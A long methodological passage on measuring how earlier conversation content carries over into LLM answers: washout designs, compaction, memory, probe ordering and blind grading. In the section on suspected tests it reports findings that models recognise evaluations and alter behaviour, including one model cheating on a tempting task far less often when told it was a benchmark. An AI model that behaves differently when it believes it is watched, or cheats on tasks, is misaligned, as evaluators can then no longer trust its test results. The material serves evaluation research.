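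In the main test, the old replies came from whichever assistant had taken part in the original chat. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model saw its own earlier replies. Two of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did slightly better with the old replies when other assistants had written them, but better without them when they had written the replies themselves. The judge also saw different background text in the two versions, so authorship may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a result based on other assistants' replies may not hold when a model sees its own.

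Researchers had a judge model check 729 answers by GPT-5.2 for errors or habits picked up from the model's earlier replies, and it flagged 104. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 flags in the three most common categories disappeared. This rules out length alone as the cause, but the complete disappearance is weaker evidence than it seems, because an answer can't repeat a mistake from a reply that has been removed, and a judge that flags an answer once may not flag a second attempt. Rerunning the same 96 turns with their original histories would show how many flags disappear without any edit.

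### Changing who wrote the history

Another way to separate the effects of the user's messages from those of the model's own replies is to have one model write the early replies and another continue. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues did this with every pairing of nine models in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). The first model wrote all the replies except the last, which the second model wrote. They compared each result with the second model's score when it had written all the replies itself. The user's messages came from existing benchmarks and did not change.

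On Multi-IF, where each of three turns adds instructions about format or content, switching models changed the success rate by −8 to +13 points. The biggest gain came from switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5-nano. On CoQA, a series of questions about a passage, switching changed the score for word overlap with the correct answer by at most about 4 points.

CoQA gives cleaner evidence of carryover than Multi-IF. The Multi-IF score depends partly on how well the first model followed the early instructions, so a strong first model can raise it without influencing the second. CoQA scores only the last answer, and the passage stays in the context, so the second model can always check it. Even so, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.5 to 4.5 points lower after replies from each of the other models than after its own.

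Khraishi and colleagues summarised the results with a simple equation. If model A writes the history and model B continues, the expected change in score is

change = μ + α(A) + β(B)

Here μ is the average change over all switches, α(A) is how much A's histories tend to help or harm other models, and β(B) is how much B tends to gain or lose from histories it didn't write. The equation accounted for 70% of the variation between pairings on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. A model's α was fairly similar on the two benchmarks, but its β was not, so a model that performs well with other models' histories on one task may not do so on another.

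Borrowed histories can change which model ranks higher. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) took five long role-playing conversations, kept the user's messages and the story's events, and rewrote the character's replies in a better or a worse style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the well-written history and below it after the poor one. Some of the change came from the judge. When the researchers kept the new replies fixed and swapped only the history shown to the judge, scores moved by 0.16, compared with 0.49 when they swapped the replies. In the running example, showing the grader only the dose question and the final answer would keep the earlier conversation from affecting its score.

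Switching models changes both the content of the replies and whether the model reading them is their author. *Position Matters More Than Channel* separates these two factors by showing a model its own earlier reasoning and answer, either as its previous turn or as quoted text. Both formats made it harder to persuade the model to abandon a correct answer. The study found no difference between them, although it could not rule out a difference of 5 points. Seeing its earlier reasoning also made the model's mistakes harder to correct. A short note giving the right answer corrected 80.2% of wrong answers when the model saw no earlier reply, but only 23.3% when its own faulty reasoning was in the context.

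## Testing whether the influence fades or can be cleared

The comparisons so far measure a history's influence at a single point in the conversation. In the running example, that point comes after a washout of 29 spreadsheet turns, but nothing yet justifies that number. Clinical trial designers have worked for decades on how long a washout should be, and their rules show what an evaluator would need to know to choose a length.

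### How trials set a washout

The usual rule bases the washout's length on the drug's *half-life*, the time the body takes to remove half of it. The FDA's *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for trials that compare two versions of a drug, gives at least five half-lives as an example of an adequate washout. After five half-lives, about 3% of the drug remains. For a drug with a 12-hour half-life, that means waiting at least two and a half days. When the half-life is several weeks, waiting may be impractical, and the guidance allows a parallel trial instead.

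Villarino (2025), in *Recommendations for a Complete Reporting of Statistical Methods in Veterinary Pharmacology*, notes that a drug's effect can outlast the drug itself, for example when the drug changes how the body breaks down medicines. The washout period should then be based on the half-life of the effect, not the drug's half-life in the blood.

Some patients can't safely stop treatment, so researchers switch them straight to the next one. In an *active washout*, researchers wait for the old treatment to wear off before measuring anything. In an *analytic washout*, they measure throughout but discard the early measurements or give them less weight. Chatters, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians*, treat the two as one technique because they overlap so much. This technique saves time when the new treatment acts slowly, because the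 old one can wear off meanwhile. But Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, warn that an analytic washout depends on untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts.

Trialists often choose a washout length without explaining why. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviewed 18 drug trials. All had washouts, ranging from one day to 12 weeks, but only two gave a reason for the length. Among 18 trials of other treatments, such as exercise and brain stimulation, nine had no washout and the other nine didn't justify theirs. Behavioural treatments have no half-life on which to base a washout. *Advancing movement and physical literacy earlier (AMPLE) program for promoting physical literacy*, the plan for a trial of an activity programme for young children, says that nobody has clearly established the best washout for such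 programmes. Some earlier trials made the washout as long as the treatment. The AMPLE researchers doubled that, with a six-week washout after three weeks of activity.

An evaluator of language models has even less basis for predicting when an influence will fade. The five-half-lives rule works because the body keeps removing the drug, but no such process removes text from a context. The influence of an early false claim may shrink as other text accumulates, but it may also level off, or return when a later message mentions the same subject.

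### The gap experiment

To find out, the evaluator can vary the gap between the exposure and the probe, for example 0, 2, 4 or 8 turns. Simply adding turns after the exposure would make the conversations with the longest gaps the longest overall, so a difference between gaps might come from length. A better method is to put the same eight filler turns in every conversation and move them from before the exposure to after it:

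| Gap | Filler turns before | Exposure or control history | Filler turns after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 turns | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 turns | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 turns | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 turns | 8 |

The dose question always comes at turn 19. The evaluator randomly assigns each run to a gap and a history, and varies which filler turns come last so that the two-turn gap doesn't always contain the same two turns. Each gap needs its own control runs, which Sid-Ali's position experiment lacked. Each run needs its own conversation, so that the context never includes an earlier answer about the dose.

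With this method, a gap of eight also puts the exposure at the start of the conversation, where a model might give it special weight. To check for this, the evaluator can run a second series in which the exposure always comes first and only the number of later turns changes. If both series give similar curves, neither the opening position nor the total length matters much.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) uses a version of the second series. The researchers inserted contaminating content at turn 0, followed it with distractor messages, and tested for its influence at eight points between 1 and 20 turns later. They used three models and four types of content, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 480 probes. The range of gaps is good, but five runs per combination is very few. Even if the content affected all five, a 95% interval for the true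 rate would run from 48% to 100%.

### Reading the curve

Suppose the evaluator runs the gap experiment on another model. The content effect, here the drop in the correction rate, is 0.12 with no gap, 0.08 after two turns, 0.06 after four and 0.05 after eight. It is tempting to treat the influence like a drug and fit a curve that decays to zero:

effect = a × e^(−kg)

where g is the gap in turns. The best fit by least squares has a = 0.114 and k = 0.131, which gives a half-life of 5.3 turns. But another curve fits at least as well:

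effect = 0.04 + 0.08 × 2^(−g/2)

Here two-thirds of the original effect halves every two turns, while the remaining third never fades.

| Gap | Observed | Decay to zero | Decay to a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 29 | not tested | 0.003 | 0.040 |

Both curves stay within about one percentage point of every observation. With 1,000 runs of each history at each gap, an observed effect would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish the curves. But at a gap of 29, they differ by almost 4 points.

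The choice of curve can therefore decide the conclusion. If the equivalence margin is 3 points, an evaluator who uses the first curve will conclude that 11 neutral turns are enough of a washout. According to the second curve, no number is enough. The first curve can't reveal a permanent effect, because its formula rules one out. (Persistence estimates from transition matrices, which record how often one kind of turn follows another, often assume decay in a similar way.)

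The second curve isn't established either, since it has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only four data points. The safest approach is to report the four effects with their intervals and note that a 5-point drop remained at the longest gap tested. Evaluators who need to know the effect at a gap of 29 should test that gap directly.

### What each kind of washout tests

Besides adding neutral turns, an evaluation can try to clear an influence by changing what the model is told about the earlier text or by removing that text.

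| Washout | What happens to the earlier text | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral turns | It stays | Does the influence fade as the conversation continues? |
| Change of topic | It stays | Does the model treat a new topic as a new start? |
| Statement that earlier content no longer applies | It stays | Can the model disregard the text when asked? |
| Compaction | A summary replaces it | Does the influence survive summarising? |
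| Deletion of turns | It goes, but later replies stay | Did the later replies preserve the influence? |
| New conversation | It goes, unless a memory feature restores some of it | Does anything outside the conversation preserve the influence? |

In the running example, the spreadsheet turns are neutral and also change the topic. To separate the two effects, the evaluator could run a version whose neutral turns are uncontroversial history questions.

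Whatever the washout, the evaluator should apply it after both the exposure and the control history. Suppose the user writes "Please disregard everything we discussed earlier" just before the dose question:

| | After true claims | After false claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 90 in 100 | 78 in 100 | −12 points |
| With the statement | 94 in 100 | 89 in 100 | −5 points |

The statement cut the content effect by 7 points. The change after false claims was 11 points, but 4 of those points also appeared after true claims, where there was no false history to clear. Looking only at the conversations with false claims would therefore overstate the statement's effect. A third version, with an unrelated message of the same length in place of the statement, would show whether any interruption works equally well.

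Compaction needs an extra check because its effect depends on what the summary contains. One summary might leave out the argument about Napoleon, while another might say that the user and the assistant agreed he won at Waterloo, which exposes the model to the false claim again. The evaluator should save the summaries and count how many mention the false claims.

Deletion is only worth testing if the model wrote its own replies during the gap. If the spreadsheet turns are fixed text, deleting the first ten turns leaves identical context in both conditions, so any difference between them is due to chance.

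### ContextEcho: compaction and reminders in coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction resets a model's behaviour during long coding work. They collected 57 sessions from 29 users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and 42 included at least one compaction.

The researchers measured how a model's manner changed over a session. In a fresh chat, a model asked for its favourite programming language usually says it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it may simply answer "Python". At chosen points in a session, the researchers copied the context, asked an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. This *snapshot-then-probe* method lets researchers measure one session many times without the questions affecting the session or each other.

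The main test used five questions about coding and the model itself. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for a plainly stated personal preference, to 3, for the usual cautious assistant answer. The control was lorem ipsum-style filler, matched to the real session in turn structure and character count. *Drift* is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

In one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 didn't drift at all on this measure. But when Opus 4.1 was asked for a single command with no explanation, its typical reply was almost eight times as long after the real session as after the filler. On plain factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no drift.

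Drift tended to appear early and then stay roughly level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by 0.68 points after one agent step, and Sonnet 4.6 had drifted by the same amount after 25 steps. Across the 57 sessions, drift was slightly lower late in a session than early on.

The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 5's drift just before and just after each of 169 compactions. Drift changed by an average of −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.019. The interval lies within the equivalence margin of ±0.08 they had set in advance, so they concluded that compaction neither resets nor amplifies drift in any meaningful way.

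The margin is wide for Sonnet 5, whose average drift was only about 0.165. A compaction that lowered drift by 0.074 would remove 45% of it and still count as no meaningful change. The result therefore rules out a full reset on average, but not a substantial partial one. The initial amount of drift is also uncertain. Sonnet 5's average drift ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 across five judge models, and was just 0.04 when their scores were combined. The single long session provides better evidence. The researchers followed four Claude models through five compactions, and three of the models had drifted strongly. Drift rose about as often as it fell.

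Even so, this isn't evidence that content from before a compaction still has influence afterwards. When Ding and colleagues replaced the real history with shuffled text or an unrelated coding session, the drift was about the same. The drift seems to come from having any real coding work in the context, which still contains coding work after a compaction, so the exposure to it never ended. To test for carryover across a compaction, an evaluator would need pairs of sessions that differ only in what came before the compaction.

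The choice of control affects the size of the measured drift. In one comparison, drift was 0.20 against filler but 0.68 against an empty context, so the filler itself accounted for most of the effect. Drift also varies widely among newer models. In tests from September 2026, it was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost zero for GPT-6.

A short reminder worked much better than compaction. In about 78 tokens, it told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and gave an example of a correctly formatted one-line command. Inserted once, it brought nearly every model close to the top score. The researchers then compared it with other insertions in ten sessions with Sonnet 5:

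| Inserted text | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchange with the same structure (three versions) | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, given at the start and again just before the question | 2.99 |

Any structured interruption helped somewhat, but the reminder's content added much more. Its effect had not faded 100 messages later.

However, one of the five questions is what kind of code the model finds most beautiful, and the model has just read in the reminder that it has no aesthetic preferences. This nearly dictates the answer that scores 3. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had not drifted. In a separate test, the model had to produce output in four exact formats that the reminder didn't mention. It succeeded 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with an unrelated exchange,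 so the reminder's content made almost no difference there.

In the running example, a message such as "Check every dose against the usual maximum" would probably raise the correction rate whether or not the false claims still influenced the model. The message might be an excellent safeguard, but a high correction rate after it wouldn't show that the influence had gone.

### When new information replaces old

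People often update what they have told a model, for example by changing a delivery address, and the old version usually stays in the context. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models a series of updates to the same item and asked for the current value. In a simple version of the test, which included the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, 331 of that model's 333 errors were outdated values of the right item. It almost never failed on prompts of the same length without updates, so length alone wasn't the cause. Stronger models can handle far more updates, but with 256 outdated values in the context, GPT-4o still gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

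Newer models often failed on a harder task. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both got all 40 right when given the final state directly. These failures are weaker evidence of lingering influence because each operation depends on the ones before it. A model that loses track of one step will give a wrong answer even if the outdated text has no particular influence on it.

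In another test, which is close to a gap experiment, the researchers moved a message stating that a preference was no longer current nearer to the question, without changing the wording of any message. Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave none in either case. At least in a weak model, mentioning old information just before the question can lead the model to use it, even if the sentence calls it outdated. A washout statement should therefore avoid repeating the exposure. "Please disregard our earlier discussion" is safer than "Please disregard the claim that Napoleon won at Waterloo".

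In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) measured the influence of replaced information inside eight open models. They wrote pairs of dialogues with the same value, such as a booking detail, in the same place, and varied only whether a later message replaced it. They then blocked the model from reading the original mention and measured how far its preference for that value fell, on a logarithmic scale. The preference fell by an average of 14.66 units when the value was still current and 6.31 when it had been replaced. Blocking the only mention of a value should lower support for it in either case, so the 6.31-unit drop doesn't by itself mean that the model was about to make a mistake, but it does show that an update weakens the old text's influence without removing it.

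Immediately after a value was updated, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. This is the opposite of what a simple half-life would predict, although later turns may have repeated the new value, which would make its first mention less important.

### Memory across conversations

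Starting a new conversation is a reliable washout only when memory features are off. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist item on whether such memory was on, and reports that it was off and that every request was independent. Both details are worth reporting in any carryover study.

Asking an assistant to forget something does not reliably clear it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which a user told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget that fact, which came up again in the next exchange. In another, a user removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and Copilot said it would not retain it, but a later reply still referred to the fact because it remained in the chat history.

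Deleting the original message may not be enough either, because later replies can contain the same information. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user said they lived in Paris, but the model later received only the last five messages, which didn't include that one. It still referred to the user's location because one of the five was an earlier reply that depended on the deleted message.

Ohrimenko's solution is to record which messages the model received each time it wrote a reply. The records form a graph that links each message to every reply written with it in the context. To delete a message, the software follows the links and also removes every reply that depends on it, directly or through other replies. In an ordinary chat, where the model receives the entire history every time, this means removing every later reply. Her system reduces the number of replies removed by giving the model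 only the few earlier messages most relevant to each question.

The graph doesn't trace the user's own reactions, so a message like "Since we agree about Waterloo..." has no link back to the model's concession that preceded it. An evaluator who wants *verified deletion* should therefore also search the remaining messages, summaries and memory entries for the deleted content. The evaluator should then delete both the exposure and the control history, ask the probe after each, and check that any remaining difference is within the equivalence margin. These checks are needed even if the assistant says it has forgotten the content.

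If the evaluator controls the whole system, saving and restoring its state is simpler than deletion:

1. Before the first session, save a *snapshot* of everything that can influence later replies, including the conversation, memory entries, files and databases.
2. Run the exposure session from one copy of the snapshot and the control session from another.
3. Wait for any background processing of memories to finish, because an immediate test could miss the effect.
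4. Open a new conversation in each copy and ask the dose question. The difference in correction rates is the carryover between sessions.
5. Restore the original snapshot and ask the dose question again. The correction rate should match that of a system that never had either session. If it doesn't, the snapshot missed something.

Commercial products rarely allow a complete snapshot, so an evaluator testing one would need a new account for each run.

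*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that stored memories affect unrelated conversations. It gave 18 models a question and a list of 4 to 16 memories about the user, in the format chat products use. In 200 cases, the memories came from a different area of life than the question and weren't needed to answer it. In another 200, the memories included the user's beliefs or identity, but the question called for a neutral, factual answer. A judge model decided whether the memories had influenced the answer inappropriately. The median failure rate was 53% in the first group and 97% in the second.

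These rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made several models fail, then kept those that also worked on other models. The judge scored answers given with the memories but didn't compare them with answers given without them, so the rates also don't isolate the memories' effect. A model that would have flattered the user anyway could still count as a failure. A control with neutral memories would separate the effect of the memories' content from the model's existing tendency to flatter.

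Another 100 cases tested whether models used relevant memories. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates in the two harmful groups, while Claude Opus 4.5 did best with the relevant memories.

Pulipaka and colleagues supplied the memories, so their test measures only how memories affect answers. Carryover between real sessions also depends on what the system stores. After the argument about Napoleon, a product might save "The user believes Napoleon won at Waterloo", "The user is interested in European history", or nothing. If it saves the false belief after 30% of such sessions, and that memory lowers the dose-correction rate by 10 points, the average carryover is 3 points, assuming the other sessions have no effect. An evaluator who wrote the memory by hand would measure 10 points, because the false belief would then be present in every test.

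## Asking and ordering the test questions

One dose question shows little about how a model handles medical errors in general, so an evaluator will usually want to add questions about ibuprofen, sleeping tablets or children's doses. If the evaluator asks them one after another at the end of the conversation, each exchange becomes part of the history for the next question and can influence the model's answer.

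Suppose the evaluator asks about paracetamol and then about ibuprofen. As before, the model corrects the paracetamol dose in 90% of runs after the control history and 78% after the false history. Suppose also that it corrects the ibuprofen dose 96% of the time if it corrected the first dose and 60% of the time if it didn't, whichever history came earlier. The correction rates for ibuprofen are then:

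- After the control history: 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 92.4%
- After the false history: 0.78 × 0.96 + 0.22 × 0.60 = 88.1%

The evaluator would find a 4.3-point drop on the ibuprofen question, although the false claims affected that answer only through the answer before it. Without the paracetamol question, the drop might be larger or disappear.

### One probe per branch

The default should therefore be one probe per branch. This takes more compute because the model has to process the history again for each probe. With 20 probes, two histories and 100 runs of each combination, the evaluator needs 4,000 conversations. If each history is 12,000 tokens long, the model processes 48 million tokens of history, compared with 2.4 million if each conversation contained all 20 probes.

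Most of that processing is repetition, which software can avoid. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) asked many questions about each transcript. Its software processed the transcript once, then ran each question as a separate continuation with no access to the others. In 32-bit arithmetic, the results almost exactly matched those from asking one question at a time. In a less precise number format, the probability of an answer differed by up to 0.03. The check covered only one participant's transcript, but a discrepancy of that size could matter when looking for a 3-point effect, so both histories should go through the same software with the same settings. Evaluators who use a commercial model can't control this, though the provider's stored intermediate computations save much of the same work.

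### Choosing the probes

A probe needs the same wording and meaning in every branch. The meaning of "How should I space them?" depends on what "them" refers to, so the probe should name the drug and the dose. It should not mention the earlier conversation or the subject of the exposure. If the model conceded a point about Waterloo, for example, another question about Waterloo would test whether it sticks to that concession, which is a different effect.

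The probe also needs room to move. In the running example, the odds of a correction fall from 90:10 to 78:22, which means that the false history divides them by about 2.5. If it did the same to every probe, the drop in percentage points would depend heavily on where each probe started:

| Correction rate after the control history | After the false history | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.8 points |
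| 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| 50% | 28% | 22 points |
| 5% | 2% | 3 points |

Real effects needn't follow this rule exactly, but it fits Sid-Ali's finding that uncertain items move most.

Models are often so certain of their answers to probes that earlier content has no room to shift them. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) asked a small open model pairs of yes-or-no questions, keeping the first answer in the conversation when asking the second question, and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. For 17 of 18 pairs, the model was almost certain of its answers, although the setup had passed every planned technical check. Changing which label stood for "yes" also altered several of the results. Kang recommends screening for both problems before interpreting the results. For a multiple-choice probe, screening for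 label effects means swapping the labels in half of the runs.

To find suitable probes, an evaluator can run a pilot with the control history and keep the probes the model gets right between, say, 20% and 95% of the time. If the model always corrects a paracetamol dose of 8 grams, a dose of 5 grams may be a better probe. The main study then needs new control runs, because some probes will have fallen in the pilot's accuracy range by chance. Choosing probes by how much the model's accuracy differs between the two histories would exaggerate the effect.

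The result applies only to the kind of probe tested. A 12-point drop on borderline errors doesn't imply a 12-point drop on obvious ones. If an obvious error is dangerous, the evaluator should still test it, since even a 1-point drop could matter. Detecting a drop that small will take many more runs.

Each probe should also have several paraphrases, and each paraphrase should appear equally often after both histories. If the correction rate drops by 20 points with one wording and hardly at all with four others, the drop is probably due to a peculiarity of that wording.

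### Hiding the history from the grader

The grading procedure can create an apparent history effect where none exists. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) scored the opening turns of some conversations with two checklist procedures, one for single turns and one for whole conversations. Opening turns have no history, yet they scored 22 to 24 points higher under the procedure for conversations. The test used only five conversations per translation system, but the difference is large. Anyone who compared single-turn scores from one procedure with multi-turn scores from the other could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the conversation.

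In *blind grading*, the grader sees the probe and the answer but not the history. In the running example, the grader gets the dose question, the reply and one narrow question, such as "Does the reply tell the user that 8 grams a day is too much?" The grader receives replies from all the arms in random order, without labels.

This is harder when the right answer depends on the history. *DailySafe* (2026) includes a case in which a garage has 2.10 metres of clearance and an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. The final request is the same in both versions. Across 60 such cases, GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan in 17% of trials when the risk was present and 85% when it wasn't. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, read each reply in context, which could have biased its grading. Such bias is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but it could explain a small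 one. A safer method is to have a blind grader record only whether the reply supports the plan, then have a program look up whether that was right for the given history.

Human graders need extra precautions. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), 15 psychiatrists scored 120 transcripts, which formed 60 matched pairs. The researchers removed formatting markers, turn counts and information about response length, and randomized the transcript order separately for each psychiatrist. No psychiatrist scored both members of a pair, so none could compare the two directly. But this means a strict grader may score one member and a lenient grader the other. The researchers balanced the assignments, which helps on average, but with only one score per transcript they could not measure how well the graders agreed.

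In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues wrote nine synthetic personas and ran a 12-turn conversation with each under three policies, making 27 matched conversations. One policy used periodic grounding prompts, another gave the model a safety persona once, and the third did not intervene. They masked the transcripts by removing the system messages, the intervention prompts and the model's reasoning, and checked how well the masking worked. Two GPT models scored how far the assistant had endorsed the persona's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

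Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). The researchers detected no difference between periodic grounding and the one-time persona.

They also tested whether the policy could still be identified from the masked text. A classifier that used only the assistant's words identified the right policy for 15 of 27 conversations (55.6%), where guessing would get about nine. Liu and colleagues therefore call the evaluation "prompt-masked rather than fully blinded". The judges may have rewarded a cautious style as well as accurate content, but the leak doesn't mean that they were biased, since an intervention that works will change what the assistant writes.

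A more basic limitation for a carryover test is that the pilot's judges scored whole conversations, including the turns when the grounding was still going on, so the 0.55 points combine immediate and lingering effects. The result also rests on nine invented personas and automated judges.

Evaluators can run the same leakage check on the final answers. If a classifier can identify which history an answer followed, they should look for the clue it used. If the clue is a phrase such as "as we agreed earlier", they can remove it from a sample of answers and see whether the grades change.

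### When the model suspects a test

It is easier to hide the experiment from the grader than from the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test and real-use transcripts and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

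Such recognition may already affect many test results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. A judge model produced these figures by reviewing evidence about each model's internal states. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse. The figures also come from Anthropic's own audit scenarios, and a conversation about spreadsheets may look much less like a test.

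Experiments disagree about whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. A quick and admittedly tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which openly stated awareness of being tested had little causal effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models, and other work in which it reduced covert actions.

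Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI offer a possible explanation in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one shifted success rates in opposite directions. A model's understanding of a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested.

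This can distort a carryover test when one history looks stranger than the other. Ten turns of insisting that Napoleon won at Waterloo may look like a test of whether the model corrects errors, while a polite chat about true history does not. Suppose the model suspects such a test in 40% of runs after the false history and 5% after the control history, and corrects the dose 98% of the time whenever it does. In the other runs, the rates are the usual 78% and 90%:

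- After the false history: 0.40 × 98 + 0.60 × 78 = 86.0%
- After the control history: 0.05 × 98 + 0.95 × 90 = 90.4%

The observed drop is 4.4 points, not 12. If the model instead interpreted the strange history as a test of politeness, it might correct the dose less often, and the evaluator would overestimate the carryover.

The filler can cause the same problem. Li and colleagues had six models judge whether real conversations with different assistants were tests. On average, the judges labeled Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as tests 41% of the time, compared with 53% for the GPT conversations and 60% for the Gemini ones. Having another model rewrite up to the last nine messages did not remove the difference. An evaluator who uses one model to write the exposure and another to write the control history could therefore accidentally make one arm look more like a test.

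The best precaution is to make the two histories equally odd. The control in which the user argues for true claims that sound wrong does this better than a friendly chat. One model should write both histories, or the tested model should write its own replies in both. Realistic material also helps. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2's awareness of testing was much closer to its production level in conversations that simulated real use than in traditional evaluations. The spreadsheet turns could come from a real conversation, with the user's permission.

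The evaluator should also measure suspicion in each arm. After some runs of each history, the evaluator can use a separate branch to replace the dose question with one about whether the conversation looks like a test. Li and colleagues found that a question that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another, so it is worth trying several wordings. If suspicion is equally common after both histories, it is less likely to explain the difference in corrections. It isn't ruled out, because the question itself may prompt the suspicion, or the model may guess a different purpose for the test in each arm.

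Dropping the runs in which the model mentions a test does not solve the problem, because it would remove more runs from one arm than from the other, and the remaining runs might no longer be comparable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and measures it without trying to remove it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

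### Several questions in one conversation

When the evaluator can't copy the system's state, the questions may have to share a conversation, and their order then needs counterbalancing.

A *Latin square* is a set of orders in which each item appears once in each position. The simplest one for four questions is 1234, 2341, 3412, 4123. It balances position but not neighbours, because question 2 directly follows question 1 in three of the four orders, and question 1 never directly follows question 2. *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026) notes the same weakness in a square for arranging neural network layers, where only 7 of the 12 possible ordered pairs of neighbours occur.

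A *balanced* Latin square, or Williams design, fixes this. The statistician E. J. Williams described the method in 1949. For four questions, one such square is:

| Order | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 |
| 2 4 1 3 | 2→4, 4→1, 1→3 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 3→1, 1→4, 4→2 |
| 4 3 2 1 | 4→3, 3→2, 2→1 |

Each question appears once in every position, and each of the 12 ordered pairs of neighbours occurs exactly once.

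For any even number of questions N, the evaluator can build a square by starting with the order 1, 2, N, 3, N−1 and so on. Adding 1 to every number gives the next order, with N going back to 1. With six questions, the first order is 1 2 6 3 5 4 and the second is 2 3 1 4 6 5. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a ten-item square to vary the order in which language models received ten therapeutic frameworks. Running each of the ten orders three times for each of 15 cases took 450 runs per model.

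An odd number of items generally needs twice as many orders as items. *Ptolemy* (2026) studied three software interfaces using six orders and assigned two of its 12 participants to each order.

*StochasT* (Qing, Mao and Gong, 2026) uses the four-question square above to evaluate models that answer questions about images. It runs each conversation in every order in the square and averages the accuracy. The supplement describes this as "systematically eliminating first-order carry-over effects", meaning the effects of one question on the next.

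The square doesn't eliminate those effects. It spreads them across the other questions. Suppose question 1 adds 0.10 to the accuracy of whichever question comes next, and no other question has any effect:

| Question | Order in which it follows question 1 | Average gain over four orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 1 2 3 4 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 2 4 1 3 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 3 1 4 2 | 0.025 |

Comparisons among questions 2, 3 and 4 are now fair, because each gains the same amount. But question 1 can't follow itself, so it gains nothing and, relative to the others, looks 0.025 harder than it is. The average for the whole battery is also about 0.019 too high.

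More generally, suppose question *i* adds cᵢ to the score on the next question. In a balanced square with N questions, the difference between the average scores for questions *j* and *k* is then off by (cₖ − cⱼ)/N. This error is zero only if cⱼ = cₖ. Similarly, the pooled estimate from a crossover trial is unbiased only when both treatments have the same carryover.

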